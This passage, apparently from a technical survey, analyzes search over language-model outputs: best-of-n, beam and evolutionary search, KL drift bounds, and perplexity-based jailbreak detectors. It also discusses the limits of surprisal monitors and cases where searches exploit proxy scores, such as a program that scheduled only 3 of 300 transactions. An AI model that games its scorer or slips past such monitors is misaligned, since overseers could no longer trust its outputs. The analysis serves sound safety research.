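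Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on six open models, using 1,012 prompts from five kinds of search and 1,012 harmless ones. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity did no better than chance. They report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.67 on this balanced set. The best windowed perplexity filter for each model scored between 0.74 and 0.83, and the new detector between 0.77 and 0.85.

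The improvement came from adding up small deviations across tokens, not from using entropy. On Llama 2 7B, accumulating entropy gave an F1 of 0.82 and accumulating surprisal gave 0.87, while looking at single tokens gave only 0.70 with entropy and 0.73 with surprisal. The advantage disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested on attacks from a kind of search they had left out when setting the threshold. On those attacks, the windowed filter did about as well as the accumulating one or slightly better.

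Even the better detector makes many mistakes. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, it caught 84% of attacks but also flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while a windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. If 4% of all prompts were attacks, only about one alarm in nine would be correct. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to choose which prompts a slower safety model should check. On a stream of 17,297 mostly harmless prompts, this cut calls to the safety model by 34% to 42% without lowering its F1.

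This approach depends on a boundary between a normal request and an optimized string. Some search outputs may have one, such as a kernel with a strange block in the middle. But best-of-n selects whole texts, so it creates no boundary. In the exploit that Poudel and colleagues found, a mutation deleted five characters, so it added no unusual passage whose surprisal could accumulate.

### From prompts to search outputs

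Together, the studies indicate that improbability reveals a search that picks tokens without regard to likelihood. The test largely fails when the search also maximizes likelihood, or when a language model generates the candidates, as it does in every search considered here, from best-of-n to AlphaEvolve.

For best-of-n, the reasoning behind the n-fold limit also restricts detection. If the filter flags a fraction f of ordinary base samples, it can flag best-of-n outputs no more often than it would flag at least one of the n draws:

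1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, the limit is 4.9% for best-of-5 and 63% for best-of-100. Search reaches this limit only if the score always prefers the texts the filter flags. If the score is unrelated to surprisal, the filter flags 1% of the outputs for any n. The ReLU shortcut came from only five samples, so such a filter would have had little chance of catching it. The limit applies to any test based only on the returned text, not just perplexity.

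Evolutionary search has no such limit, because its later candidates come from other prompts. Its programs could become highly improbable under the original prompt, and comparing them with base samples might reveal this, but none of the filter studies tested it. A program with high surprisal compared with base samples of similar length and kind would be worth inspecting, though a normal value would not be evidence that the search had stayed close to the base model.

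If the search itself discarded improbable candidates, likelihood would become part of its objective, which is when filters work worst. The returned programs would pass the filter because the search had selected them to pass it, so their normal surprisal would no longer be independent evidence.

Filtering prompts is an imperfect guide to monitoring search outputs, because drift should be easier to detect than a determined jailbreak attempt. An adversary who learns about a filter can change tactics to evade it, whereas search usually selects outputs by a score that doesn't depend on how they will be monitored. The engineer also has a better reference for setting the false-alarm rate, because the base model can generate as many ordinary outputs as needed, while nobody can sample from everything users might type.

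Searching over a language model's outputs is more like searching for jailbreak prompts when a neural network does the scoring. The scorer then takes each output as input, and repeated selection can find texts that it overrates, much as a jailbreak search finds prompts that a model mishandles. Since the candidates come from a language model, these texts would probably resemble fluent jailbreak prompts more than gibberish ones.

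A surprisal monitor can also flag a good output without making an error, unlike a prompt filter that flags a harmless question. When the monitor flags a fast, correct kernel, the base model may indeed hardly ever write such a kernel, and the search may have been meant to find one.

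## Can a sequential search budget be converted into a best-of-n count?

Best-of-n would be a convenient unit for measuring other searches, because n alone is enough to bound its drift from the base model. A beam search might be equivalent to best-of-500, and an evolutionary run to best-of-a-million. These comparisons require a conversion rate between sequential and independent samples. In a model simple enough to calculate exactly, the rate is very large, and it varies by a factor of more than 30 depending on which quantity the two searches have to match.

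### Twenty bits

Suppose the base model writes 20 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the score is the number of ones. A single string scores 10 on average, and best-of-4 on whole strings scores about 12.3. Blockwise best-of-n with one-bit blocks draws four candidates for each bit and keeps a 1 if any candidate is 1. Both methods generate 80 bits, but in the blockwise method a position ends up as 0 only if all four candidates are 0. This has probability 1/16, so the average score is 20 × 15/16 = 18.75.

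Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible strings have 19 or more ones, so finding one by sampling whole strings independently takes about 50,000 samples on average.

Matching the KL divergence gives a different count. Each bit adds ln 2 − h(1/16) = 0.46 nats, where h is the binary entropy, so the 20 bits add 9.2 nats. The best-of-n formula reaches 9.2 nats at about 27,000 strings. The formula overstates the divergence because many strings have the same score. An exact calculation, with ties broken at random, gives about 42,000 strings.

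| What best-of-n on whole strings has to match | Strings needed |
|---|---|
| An 87% chance of 18 or more ones | 10,300 |
| KL divergence, by the formula | 27,000 |
| KL divergence, calculated exactly | 42,000 |
| Average wait for 19 or more ones | 50,000 |
| Average score of 18.75 | 59,000 |
| A 28% chance of 20 ones | 337,000 |

The counts differ because the two searches produce different distributions of results. Best-of-42,000 returns 18 or 19 ones about 96% of the time. Bit-by-bit selection gets all 20 ones in 28% of runs, but 17 or fewer in 13%. No value of n reproduces that distribution, so a conversion to best-of-n can match only one feature of it.

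Surprisal doesn't help here because every string has the same surprisal, 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats, whether it contains ten ones or twenty.

Suppose that strings with 18 or more ones have a hidden defect that the score doesn't measure. Bit-by-bit selection returns a defective string 87% of the time, while best-of-4 on whole strings does so 0.08% of the time, even though both generate the same number of bits. But best-of-42,000, which has about the same KL divergence as bit-by-bit selection, returns a defective string in more than 99.9% of runs. Which search looks more dangerous therefore depends on whether the comparison holds computation or KL divergence fixed.

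### The assumptions behind the large rate

These numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that the bits are independent, so choosing a 1 now never makes a later 1 less likely. The second is that the score is a sum over the bits, so the candidate with the most ones so far is always the best one to keep.

Under these assumptions, the rate grows exponentially with length. With 40 bits, sampling four candidates per bit still gives 15/16 of the maximum score on average. But finding a string with at least 38 ones, the same proportion as 19 out of 20, takes about 1.3 billion independent strings instead of 50,000.

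Changing the score can remove the sequential search's advantage. Suppose the bits are still independent, but a string scores zero if its first bit is 1 and otherwise scores its number of ones. A search that keeps the candidate with the most ones so far now chooses the wrong first bit in 15 runs out of 16. It averages 1.1, whereas best-of-4 on whole strings averages about 10. A single unselected string averages 4.75, so the sequential search does worse than even best-of-1.

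A better scorer recovers most of the loss. A process reward model that correctly predicted the average final score from each point would give a higher score to a 0 at the first bit and to a 1 at each later bit. The average would then be 19 × (15/16)² = 16.7. The base model, the final score and the number of bits generated are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the search scores unfinished strings.

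### Putting earlier answers back into the prompt

Evolutionary search mostly works with complete programs, which it adds to the prompt. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyze a simplified search of this kind. They assume that the language model learned from several sources, each with its own way of answering, and that it infers from the earlier answers in the prompt which source to imitate. Its probability for an answer is then a weighted average:

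p(answer | prompt, earlier answers) = Σ (weight of source) × (source's probability of the answer)

Earlier answers in the prompt change how much weight the model gives each source, but not the sources themselves. Whatever the search puts in the prompt, the model's probability of writing the best answer therefore can't exceed the highest probability that any single source gives it.

This leads to two lower bounds on the number of samples. Suppose one answer is best and the search must come within ε of its score, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the worst case, independent sampling needs at least (1 − ε)/p samples, where p is the base model's probability of the best answer. Best-of-n needs only a logarithmic factor more than this bound. For sequential sampling, the lower bound is (1 − ε)/p*, where p* is the best source's probability of writing that answer. This bound is never higher than the one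 for independent sampling.

Suppose a source with a weight of 1% writes the best answer one time in ten and the other sources never write it. The base model then writes it once in a thousand samples, and the two bounds are about 1,000 and 10 samples. Their ratio can never exceed the inverse of the best source's weight, which is 100 here. The 20-bit model has only one source, so adding finished strings to the prompt would not help, although selecting bit by bit helps a great deal.

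A lower bound does not guarantee that any search reaches it. Yu and colleagues therefore analyze a method that puts an answer in the prompt only if its score passes a threshold, and waits until it has m such answers before using them. On hard problems, apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

M* + √(n̄ (M − M*))

samples. M and M* are the two lower bounds, and n̄ is m divided by the chance that a base sample passes the threshold. If the method needs three answers and one sample in 33 passes, n̄ is about 100. In the example above, the total is then about 325 samples instead of 1,000, a saving of a factor of three. When M is below n̄, the problem is so easy that best-of-n would finish before the filtered answers could help, and there is no saving.

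The proof assumes that high-scoring answers come much more often from the best source than from any other. Yu and colleagues warn that if they don't, the feedback can amplify the error and lead the search to exploit the score.

A version without the waiting period consistently beat best-of-n at equal numbers of generated answers, in tests of two small Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Its lead persisted or grew with the budget on two sets, but best-of-n gradually caught up on the other three. A sequential search that kept earlier answers regardless of their score did slightly worse than best-of-n on the easier problems in one set and much better on the hardest. The conversion rate therefore varied with difficulty even when the model and scorer stayed the same.

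### Finding the first mistake

Finding where an attempt went wrong can reduce the number of attempts needed much further. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) studies models that try a problem, criticize the attempt and try again, with all earlier attempts in context. If a solution has L steps and the model gets each one right with probability at most p, an independent attempt succeeds with probability at most p^L, so the number of independent attempts needed grows exponentially with L.

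For example, suppose a model has to guess a secret string of 20 bits. Guessing whole strings takes about a million attempts on average. But suppose the model learns after each failure which bit was the first wrong one, and never repeats that mistake. Each failure then corrects one of the 20 bits, so the model needs at most 21 attempts.

The theorem allows for less reliable feedback. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of attempts is at most

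L W m + (L W / (q η)) ln(1/γ) + (1/q²) ln(1/δ)

W is the number of options at each step, and m is the number of times a mistake must recur before the model can recognize it. Once it can, the model identifies the first wrong step with probability q. Each time the model flags a step, it lowers the log odds of choosing that step again by η. The lowest probability of a correct next step is γ, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the other quantities stay fixed, the bound grows only linearly with L. A small γ raises the bound only slightly, because 1/γ appears only inside a logarithm.

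The saving depends on finding mistakes early. Wolf and colleagues prove that if feedback on an L-step solution points only to mistakes in the second half until none are left there, the chance of a correct first step does not improve for 2^(L/2) attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for 20 steps. This is because flagging a late step rules out only a few continuations, while flagging the first wrong step rules out everything that follows from it. If the feedback always flags a step within a fixed distance of the first mistake, the bound on attempts grows exponentially with that distance.

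In kernel writing, some feedback locates the problem and some doesn't. A compiler error often identifies the line at fault, but a slow runtime doesn't show which decision caused it. A search that fixes broken kernels may therefore save far more samples than one that speeds up working kernels, even with the same model.

The experiments support parts of the theory. Wolf and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model arithmetic and equation-solving problems, each with one inserted error, and asked it to find the error. The model named the exact step in a substantial share of cases, and in some of the others it named a later step. But the theorem also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has already rejected. Current reasoning models do return to such steps, and Wolf and colleagues attribute many failures to these loops.

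### The tenfold saving from blockwise search

Beirami and colleagues cite an earlier experiment for the tenfold saving from blockwise search. That experiment, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), used a small Google model and scored responses by length. Drawing six candidates per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50, an eightfold saving.

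Length is an unusually favorable score because each additional token adds to it, much as each 1 does in the 20-bit model. The number of selections was also small. By the best-of-n formula, best-of-50 has a divergence of 2.9 nats, and choosing among six candidates adds at most 0.96 nats per block, so equal divergences imply about three blocks per response. Three selections leave the rate far less room to grow than the 20 in the 20-bit model.

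The result did not carry over to scores people care about more. When Mudgal and colleagues optimized helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger model as judge, blockwise search improved the responses substantially but did not match best-of-n at the same KL divergence. The same happened with summaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to blockwise search because the figure used for its divergence was an upper bound, which can be especially loose for short blocks.

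The scorer is another likely cause. On pairs of complete responses, the scorer built for unfinished text picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it was trained to predict. A second scorer, whose predictions of length were noisier, did poorly in blockwise search even when length was the goal. Smaller blocks, which let the search select more often, generally made the trade-off between quality and divergence worse. Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks of more than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-n would disappear. A tenfold saving therefore reasonably describes one experiment, but it is not a general conversion factor for blockwise search.

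### Comparisons at equal budgets

For searches over whole programs, researchers usually fix a budget and compare scores. When the budget is a number of candidates, sequential search tends to score clearly higher than best-of-n. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), the task is to reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. With 40 candidates each, an iterative search reached an average pass rate of 63.7%, compared with 40.3% for best-of-n. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that manage mobile networks. Over 64 proposals, evolutionary search kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws.

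In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a simple sequential search that repeatedly generates many edits to the best program so far and keeps the best result. With equal numbers of model outputs, it clearly beat repeated edits to the original program at packing circles. It also found the best solutions to a problem posed by Erdős about overlapping functions, but there was no significant difference on a problem about sums and differences of sets. Each problem used a different language model, so the variation could be due to the task or the model.

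Comparing methods by number of candidates favors sequential search, because its prompts contain earlier programs and take more compute to process. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* measured token use in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. At equal token budgets, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. That problem asks for points placed in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle.

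Measuring the search budget in tokens instead of proposals lowered the average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07, a smaller change than the paper's title suggests. Removing exploits mattered far more on one task, where a program found by evolution appeared five times as good as the best independent sample because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. After the researchers required complete schedules, evolution's advantage on that task fell to 2%.

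The model also affects the result. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud providers, evolution and sampling scored within 5% of each other with GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution scored 53% to 59% higher than sampling.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared methods by price instead, spending $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A simple sequential method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of these outcomes may be due to chance. In a separate comparison, ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three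 when Gideoni and colleagues removed most of the hints.

A better prompt can account for all of the apparent gain from search. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested a tree method for planning workflows that did not use earlier results to guide later ones. With eight outputs per task, the tree method produced at least one correct plan for 143 tasks, compared with 133 for ordinary independent sampling and 145 for independent sampling with the tree method's prompt. An exchange rate based on the tree method's gain over ordinary sampling would wrongly attribute the prompt's effect to search.

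Evolutionary search also has no fixed conversion rate between depth and independent runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, calculated the best way to divide a budget between separate runs and iterations of each run. With about 800 proposals for a scheduling task, one method did best with four runs of 196 iterations and another with 36 runs of 22. On a different task, a third method gained nothing after 40 iterations, so further proposals were better used for new runs. The best division also changed with the total budget.

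### From a score margin to a number of samples

Best-of-n improves so slowly as n grows that matching a small advantage in score can take a huge number of samples. The conversion rate from sequential search to best-of-n therefore depends on how much independent sampling still gains from a larger budget.

In the token comparison with GPT-5 mini, the last doubling of independent samples improved the best score on Cloudcast by 3.6%. If further doublings did the same, making up a 5% disadvantage would take about 2.6 times as many samples. On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling added only 1.4%, so making up a 23% disadvantage would take about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples. On circle packing it added nothing measurable, so there is no basis for converting evolution's advantage of up to 4% into a sample count. These are extrapolations, and the true numbers would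 be higher if gains shrank with each doubling. Even so, the estimated multiples range from less than three to tens of thousands within one set of experiments.

No general rate converts a sequential search budget into a best-of-n count, but an engineer can estimate one for a particular setup by drawing a large set of independent samples for the same task, with the same model, prompt and final scorer, and plotting the expected best score against n. The rate is the n at which this curve reaches the sequential search's average score, divided by the number of independent samples that the search's token budget could have produced. It applies only to that search depth and that scorer for unfinished work, and the calculation has to exclude outputs that exploit the score. If the sequential search scores higher than every independent sample, the curve gives only a lower limit on the rate.

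## Do beam and tree search exploit the score sooner than best-of-n?

A search exploits its score when it finds outputs that score higher than their quality warrants. Beam search has more chances to do this than best-of-n because it selects after every step instead of once at the end. In experiments, it often loses its lead over best-of-n as the budget grows, and with a scorer used outside its domain, it can do worse than a single unselected sample. But the experiments compare searches at equal budgets or widths, so they don't show whether beam search exploits the score sooner when both methods have moved equally far from the base model.

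### Beam search at large budgets

In 2024, Snell and colleagues gave best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search the same process reward model and a budget of up to 256 solutions per problem. The base model was PaLM 2-S*, an older Google model, and the test set was 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. All three methods added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

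Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation of the scorer. Some searches returned solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others returned solutions of only one or two steps. Best-of-n also easily exploited an earlier scorer trained on GPT-4's solutions, so the researchers replaced that scorer.

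Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-n on the next two levels, and no method made much progress on the hardest. They argue that the scorer is already mostly right on easy problems, so stronger selection mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the base model seldom writes a correct solution, so guidance helps more.

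Lookahead search, the strongest optimizer of the three, generally did worst at equal budgets. It may also have exploited the score, but a simpler possible explanation is that it produced fewer solutions. With three steps of lookahead, each solution uses four times as much of the budget, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 solutions.

Equal budgets also allow very different amounts of drift from the base model. Selecting among 256 complete solutions allows at most 5.5 nats, by the n-fold limit. If beam search continues each surviving path four times and a solution takes eight steps, the density ratio is at most 256 × 4⁷, which corresponds to a limit of 15.2 nats. Beam search may have declined first simply because it had drifted further.

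### Hard and unfamiliar problems

Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is correct. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They used two scorers. One estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from an unfinished solution, and the other, a process reward model, rated each step for correctness.

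When each method returned one solution, beam search with the process reward model covered over 20 percentage points more of the GSM8K problems, but it had fallen behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH, search with the other scorer fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Beam search fell behind even though it used far more computation, generating eight candidates per step for every solution it returned.

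The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models, DeepSeekMath 7B. In the last two rows, the training data left out the level tested.

| MATH problems | Success scorer, 1 solution | Success scorer, 32 solutions | Step scorer, 1 solution | Step scorer, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
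| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Harder problems have fewer viable paths (unfinished solutions that can still reach the right answer), and the scorer most often discarded all of them when there were few. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the success scorer, the model had written a viable path but the scorer had dropped it. The definition of "viable" was generous, though. On MATH, a path counted if any of 16 continuations reached the right answer, so a path with a 5% chance of success per continuation would qualify more than half the time.

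Reduced variety probably explains part of the deficit. Repeated sampling uses no score, so scoring errors cannot hurt it. Its 32 independent attempts may also try many approaches, while the solutions in a beam often share most of their steps. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues measured this in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) with a diversity index (1 minus the average similarity of the texts). On MATH problems, the index was 0.49 for independent samples and 0.15 for beam search.

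An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports this interpretation. They replaced strict ranking with random selection weighted by the score. At the weakest weighting, a path scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to survive than one scored 0. Yet on the unfamiliar problems, this nearly random selection kept a viable path about 11 percentage points more often than strict ranking did.

The different measures may also explain why Snell and colleagues found the decline on easy problems and Yu and colleagues found it on hard ones. On easy problems, almost any method generates the right answer at least once, so coverage cannot differ much between methods, but a search that has to return a single answer can still return a wrong one.

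### Later comparisons with best-of-n

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested one small Qwen model with one process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree methods generated considerably more tokens. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the reward model's scores also sometimes led best-of-8 to select a wrong solution when a correct one was available.

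Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, tested two models on four sets of problems. With 16 candidates, beam search beat best-of-n in one of the eight model and problem-set pairings, tied in one and lost in six. With 64 candidates, it won four, tied one and lost three. Beam search therefore compared better at the larger budget, the reverse of what Snell and colleagues found, which suggests that a larger budget doesn't always favor best-of-n. However, many of the differences are small, and two of the sets contain only 30 problems.

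### How selection inflates a noisy score

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep a candidate that the scorer has overrated. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate when this becomes a problem. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and the rest are wrong. The correct one is better by an amount Δ, and every score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about

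σ √(2 ln(n − 1))

For large n this is practically the same as σ √(2 ln n). The correct candidate gets only one draw of noise, which averages zero. Search should help as long as the inflation is smaller than Δ. Setting the two equal gives the largest useful pool of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ/σ = 2.33, the exponent is 2.33²/2 = 2.71 and the limit is about 16 candidates. That corresponds to a width of 4 in the beam search that Dalal and colleagues used, where each of k surviving paths gets k continuations. Halving the scorer's noise would quadruple the exponent and raise the limit to about 52,000 candidates, so improving the scorer matters far more than widening the beam.

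The limit is very cautious. For 15 wrong candidates, the average inflation is 1.74σ, lower than the approximation's 2.33σ, so inflation would only reach Δ at about 60 candidates. In a pool of 16, the correct candidate still scores highest 70% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 6% of the time.

Accuracy falls in larger pools only because the model includes a single correct candidate, which Dalal and colleagues call the hardest case. With one correct candidate in 160, accuracy drops to 38%. With ten in 160, the same proportion as one in 16, it is 96%. As with regressional Goodhart, independent noise of this kind cannot make selection worse than no selection.

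Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a process reward model scored the candidates, going from a single sample to a beam of width 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. When the score was perplexity (lower is better), the same change raised Qwen's accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered Llama's by 5.4 and Mistral's by 3.9. Both losses are smaller than two standard errors, so the results are better evidence that searching on perplexity doesn't help than that it hurts accuracy.

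These results fit the theory but hardly test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. A ratio of 2.33 is only the value that would put the limit at width 4. They also did not run best-of-n or try wider beams, which could have shown a downturn with the process reward model.

The perplexity runs provide direct evidence that score and quality can diverge. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 cases in which the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, and the wrong solution consistently had the better score. The search had found more probable text, so a monitor that looks for high surprisal would have missed the problem. These cases don't show how often this happens, because Dalal and colleagues selected only cases where the search failed.

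*From r to Q* (2024) also found that beam search for probable text can make outputs worse. It tested a 6-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to write summaries, and used GPT-4 as the judge. Using two beams improved the summaries, but using more than two made them worse and much longer.

### Errors that accumulate with depth

Best-of-n makes one selection per problem, while beam search can lose the right answer at every step. Joo and Klabjan prove a limit on how often a search survives all these selections. They start with a search that keeps only the top candidate. Let δₜ be a lower bound on the chance of losing every viable path at step t. The chance of still having one after T steps is then at most the average, over possible runs, of

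(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)

If the chance of a fatal error is 5% at each step, a search avoids one 66% of the time over eight steps and 36% of the time over twenty. A fatal error can occur because the model writes no viable continuation or because a wrong candidate outscores all the viable ones. Drawing more candidates makes it less likely that none is viable, but can make it more likely that a wrong one scores highest.

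Wider beams reduce the problem but don't remove it. A beam of width w loses every viable path only if at least w wrong candidates outscore all the viable ones. In the earlier pool of 16 candidates, with one correct and Δ/σ = 2.33, keeping only the top candidate loses the correct one 30% of the time, while keeping the top four loses it 6% of the time. If every step were like this, the chance of keeping a viable path through eight steps would be 6% with a beam of width one and 59% with a beam of width four.

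Best-of-n would almost never solve the same problem, because an unguided solution would have to get a one-in-sixteen choice right eight times in a row. Accumulated errors therefore limit how much beam search can gain from its scorer, but they do not imply that it does worse than best-of-n.

Scorers are also less reliable at early steps. Cinquin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between score and correctness near the end of a solution, but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since even a perfect scorer cannot predict with certainty how the model will continue.

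Small errors also build up in searches that sample in proportion to the scores. In the three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the shift in the output distribution grows with the square root of the number of steps. In another of their examples, the scores lag by one step. They don't help in choosing the next step but show whether the previous one was good, so only a search that can backtrack benefits from them.

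### Scorers outside their field

Unlike independent noise, systematic errors in the score can make search worse than no search. Fadeeva and colleagues used a process reward model trained on mathematics to guide a small Qwen model on five sets of problems. Beam search kept five paths and tried five continuations of each. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last three sets are not mathematical.

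| Problems | Single sample | Beam search, top-scoring solution | Beam search, majority vote | 25 independent samples, score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 43.6 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 44.8 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | 44.2 | 38.0 | 56.6 | 56.2 |

On the last three sets, the top-scoring solution from beam search was worse than a single sample. A majority vote among the beam's finished solutions was better than a single sample, so much of the loss came from choosing the final solution by score. Best-of-n also chooses by score, but the comparison does not include the top-scoring solution out of 25 independent samples, so it does not show whether best-of-n would have done as badly.

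A search can get high scores from this scorer without solving the problem, as one failed solution shows. The task was to find how many terms at the start of a sequence could all be prime. Beam search calculated one term after another, up to the twenty-first, instead of starting a proof. The steps were correct and scored 0.999 or 1.000, but they made no progress. Fadeeva and colleagues also trained a scorer to predict whether a path would eventually succeed. With that scorer, the top-scoring solution from beam search beat a single sample on all five sets.

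They also increased the number of paths and the number of continuations together, from one to eight, on 100 problems from each of three sets. With the original scorer, beam search's performance did not decline on MATH, which is close to the scorer's training data. It began to decline at about five of each on OlympiadBench and three of each on ScienceQA.

Fadeeva and colleagues then added random noise to the scores. Accuracy generally fell, and on ScienceQA beam search lost more than their own method, which accepts steps at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In a similar test by Joo and Klabjan on 100 MATH problems, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy under noise with a standard deviation of 1, while a version that balances score against the diversity of the surviving paths lost 1.4%. Random noise makes a score less informative but gives the search no consistent error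 to exploit, so these tests measure tolerance of a poor scorer more than exploitation.

### Lower accuracy or a wider gap

A fall in accuracy does not prove exploitation, since a search can also lose accuracy by losing variety. The gap between score and accuracy can also widen while accuracy rises. Suppose a scorer gives ordinary samples an average 60% chance of being correct, and 60% of them are. If beam search then returns solutions with an average score of 95%, of which 70% are correct, accuracy has risen by ten points, but the average score now exceeds it by 25 points. The accuracy gains that Dalal and colleagues found with the process reward model could conceal such a gap.

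Detecting exploitation therefore requires both the score and the true quality at each level of optimization. The gold-model experiment recorded both for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The beam search studies report accuracy or coverage by budget or beam width, but none plots these results against the score reached or an estimate of drift.

| Study | Beam search compared with | Results given by |
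|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Best-of-n with summed scores | Budget in solutions |
| Yu and colleagues | Repeated sampling without selection | Number of returned solutions |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Best-of-8 | One setting per method |
| Dalal and colleagues | Single sample | Beam width |
| *From r to Q* | Single beam | Number of beams |
| Joo and Klabjan | Best-of-n | Budget in candidates |
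| Fadeeva and colleagues | Single sample and voting | Tokens and computation |

### A comparison at equal drift

An experiment that changed only how often the search selects candidates would settle the question. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) provides a suitable setting, the number of steps between selections. Selecting after every step gives beam search, and selecting only at the end gives best-of-n.

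Drift has to be measurable at every setting, so the search should keep only one path. It then becomes blockwise best-of-n, and the estimators for ordinary best-of-n apply to each block. Eight blocks with four candidates each have a drift of at most 5.1 nats, the same bound as best-of-440. Because that bound can be loose for short blocks, the researchers would adjust the number of candidates until the two methods' estimated drifts matched.

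Every version must also maximize the same score, so the scorer for unfinished solutions should predict the proxy score of the finished one. A gold model or an exact checker should measure the true quality of the results. The researchers would plot proxy score and true quality against drift for each block length. If true quality peaked at a lower drift with short blocks, frequent selection would exploit the score sooner. If the curves coincided, an earlier decline at equal budgets could be due to greater drift.

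Running the experiment with two scorers would help identify the cause. One would be a trained model, and the other would have the base model finish each candidate many times and average the proxy scores. If short blocks did worse only with the trained scorer, the cause would be its inaccurate scores for unfinished outputs. This result is more likely in theory, because the tilted distribution has the highest average score for a given drift, and two searches that both came close to it would return nearly the same outputs, with the same flaws.

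Wider beams would still be harder to place on the plot, because researchers can only put a lower limit and a very loose upper limit on how far these beams move outputs from the base model.

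## Does a limit on drift limit the harm?

A limit on KL divergence offers little protection against rare disasters. Suppose a coding model usually writes harmless GPU kernels, but one sample in a million contains a command that deletes the user's files. Best-of-100 drifts at most 3.6 nats from the base model. By the n-fold limit, it makes any output at most 100 times as likely, so it returns a file-deleting kernel in at most one in ten thousand runs, even if the scorer ranks such kernels first. Another search could drift only 3.5 nats and return a file-deleting kernel in 30% of runs.

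### How 3.5 nats can allow a disaster

The second search returns a file-deleting kernel 30% of the time and an ordinary harmless sample the rest of the time. Its KL divergence is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.000001) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.999999) = 3.78 − 0.25 = 3.53 nats

This search makes file-deleting kernels 300,000 times as likely as under the base model. But KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which is only 12.6 for these kernels, and they have 30% of the weight in that average. Protecting against rare outcomes requires limiting the largest density ratio, which is 100 for best-of-100.

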